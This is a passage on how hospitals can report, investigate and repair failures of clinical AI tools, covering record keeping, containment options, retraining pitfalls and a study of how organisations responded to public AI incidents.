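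Joyce and colleagues note that the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance describes safety events broadly enough to include declining performance and near misses. A measured fall in a model's sensitivity would therefore count even if it had not yet hurt anyone. But Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, describe the guidance as non-binding, and the Joint Commission and CHAI call it an initial, high-level document.

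Confidential reporting should help hospitals that fear lawsuits, but it can remove useful information. If an independent body receives ten reports about one model without names or dates, it can't tell whether ten hospitals have the problem or one hospital has reported it ten times. Giving each hospital a code number would solve this without revealing its name.

### Linking an event to a system

An ordinary safety-report form has fields for what happened to the patient and perhaps for the drug or device involved. Nicoleta Economou, who leads Duke Health's AI evaluation programme, said at an event covered by Healthcare Innovation that many settings have no consistent way to link a safety event to a specific AI system. Duke manages more than 100 algorithms, so if a report recorded only that AI was involved, a reviewer would still have to work out which algorithm was responsible and which version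 was running that day.

Ratwani calls MedStar's own reporting option "a weak solution" because staff may encounter a problem caused by AI and blame something else, especially if the model misses a patient and sends no alert.

Hospitals would do better not to depend on the reporter. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool. If the hospital also logs each time a tool scores a patient, software can check every safety report against the log and list the tools that scored that patient in the previous day, including those that gave a low score and sent no alert. But the warning model scores almost everyone on the ward, so nearly every report from the ward would match. A match shows only that the model was running, so a clinician still has to judge whether it contributed. At Duke, a clinical reviewer who knows about AI helps review flagged events and works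 with the people responsible for the tool.

### What an investigator needs

The common fields described earlier let hospitals compare incidents. Finding the cause of one takes more detailed evidence, and some of it disappears quickly.

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | An update or a new alert threshold can look like a change in the patients |
| Input state | Staff may later correct a blood test, so the patient's record no longer matches what the model received |
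| Output, including low scores | Without low scores, nobody can study the patients the model missed |
| User's response | It separates wrong outputs from correct ones that staff ignored |
| Subgroup | A fault may affect only some patients |
| Consequence | A wrong output may have changed nothing, or may have delayed treatment |
| Amount of use | Thirty misses among 100 true cases are very different from 30 among 1,000 |

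The input state has to include technical details that seem trivial, such as the file format. Ong and colleagues exported the same eye scan in three formats and gave each version to software that marks the layers of the eye. The software marked one version correctly, drew the retina with gaps in another, and failed to mark a boundary properly in the third. The images differed only slightly, at the level of pixels. An investigator who had kept the scan but not the exact file given to the software could easily have missed the cause.

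Investigators can also use saved versions and inputs to test why a model's performance fell. Suppose its sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% in a month when the hospital installed both a software update and the new laboratory machine. Investigators can run the earlier version on that month's inputs. If it flags 80% of the patients who were deteriorating, the update is probably to blame. If it flags only 70%, they should look at the machine or at changes in the patients. Both versions score the same patients, so differences between months can't explain a gap between their results.

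Keeping all these records creates a privacy problem. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that an organisation can't legally share without consent. The hospital can keep the full record under its own controls and give the supplier only what the investigation needs, but the two have to agree on this before an incident, because the logs may be gone after a month of negotiation.

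### Containing and repairing the failure

Several responses are available, and each suits a different cause.

| Response | When it fits | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the system | Serious harm is continuing and staff have a safe alternative | Patients lose the correct alerts too |
| Return to an earlier version | An update caused the fault | Old faults return, and the old version may not suit new equipment |
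| Recalibrate | The model still ranks patients correctly, but its probabilities are wrong | Different patients may get alerts |
| Retrain | The inputs now mean something different | The model may get worse at cases it used to handle, or learn from records it has shaped |
| Restrict to some patients or settings | The model fails in a part of its use that staff can identify | Everyone outside the limits loses the benefit |
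| Redesign the workflow | The outputs are good, but staff ignore or misread them | Work may move to somebody else |
| Review past decisions | Wrong outputs have already affected people | The review takes staff away from current patients |

Before changing the model, the hospital should copy the version in use, its settings and the recent inputs and outputs. If engineers replace the model straight away, performance may recover, but nobody will be able to reproduce the failure. The hospital should also make one change at a time when patients' safety allows. If it retrains the model and hires more night nurses in the same week, it won't know which change helped.

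When the danger is too great to wait, the hospital can hide the alerts from staff and leave the model running in the background. This stops bad alerts from affecting care and still gives investigators new scores to study. Staff will need another way to find deteriorating patients in the meantime. Joyce and colleagues advise preparing a substitute workflow before the tool goes into use.

Recalibrating a model can change care a great deal. In the earlier example of a better treatment, the risk for 200 sicker patients fell from 30% to 20%, while the model kept estimating 30%. Recalibration would correct the estimates. But if the hospital sends an alert whenever the estimated risk exceeds 25%, none of those 200 patients would get one any more, and 40 of them would still deteriorate. The hospital has to reconsider its alert threshold at the same time.

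Retraining is harder. According to Ong and colleagues, it requires diagnosing the drift, getting new data with correct labels, and validating the model carefully. They also warn of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old ability as it learns a new one. A model they obtained from a collaborator had learned to measure a layer in healthy eyes and made large errors on diseased ones. Extra training on diseased eyes fixed the errors in the example they show, but they still ask how to do this without making the model worse on healthy eyes.

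Retraining the model on the hospital's records could also make it underestimate risk. Staff help many flagged patients in time, so the records show only 7.5% of them deteriorating, when 25% would have done so without help. The retrained model would learn that such patients are fairly safe and give lower scores to the patients the alerts had been protecting. To avoid this, reviewers could mark the patients who would probably have deteriorated without treatment, or the hospital could retrain it on data from a period when staff couldn't see the alerts.

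Restricting the model can make unequal care worse, because excluding a group for which it works less well also takes away the correct alerts the group was still getting. A restriction makes more sense when the failure comes from a particular machine or ward and staff there can watch patients more closely. Changes to the workflow also need a check on whom they burden. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that filtering alerts before they reach doctors can reduce the doctors' load while moving work elsewhere.

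These repairs protect only future patients. If a fault in the language model that drafts discharge letters lasted three weeks, and the hospital sends 1,000 letters a month, about 700 letters may need checking. The hospital could start with patients whose medication changed, since a line missing from their letters could still hurt them. A lender or welfare office would need to reopen refusals, because the people it wrongly refused may not know they have grounds to complain.

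The hospital should then measure again before it closes the incident. One better month is weak evidence that the repair worked. If staff were helping only 46 patients a month and the repair did nothing, chance alone would still produce a month with more than 50 almost one time in five.

### What organisations did after public incidents

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. The researchers used a language model to extract the responses reported in one news article per entry, then sorted them into 32 types. They could classify 6,893 of the entries. The ranges below span the three databases, and one entry can include several responses.

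| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restriction of the system or its use | 20–25% |
| Compensation or another financial or market measure | 13–16% |
| Training or support for people | 11–17% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

The model found no response in 2,803 entries (29%). Many of those organisations may have responded later. The study used the first article linked to each entry, and a first report can easily appear before anyone has investigated or fixed the problem.

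Responses to individual incidents vary. The technology news site CNET corrected more than half of its AI-written stories, and its owner paused AI-written articles, but within weeks CNET was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, the airline said it would update the chatbot but didn't refund the passenger until a tribunal ordered it to pay about C$812. In three court cases where lawyers had cited decisions invented by AI, judges penalised the lawyers or their firms, and the articles about these cases mentioned no restriction on the AI tools. The courts held the users responsible, which may be right when a lawyer didn't check a citation, but it leaves the tool unchanged for other lawyers.

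The counts are a poor guide to what organisations do in general. Lawsuits and fines are public, while a company can retrain a model or change a workflow without telling anyone. Popchanovska and colleagues also count announced measures without checking whether anyone carried them out. Denial is probably more common than 3–4%, since articles rarely report that an organisation stayed silent. Some labels are also wrong. One entry about a false murder accusation by ChatGPT was labelled as a restriction because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended a different product.

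The study also didn't measure whether any response worked. To learn that, researchers would have to follow the same systems after the repair and count how often the failure came back.
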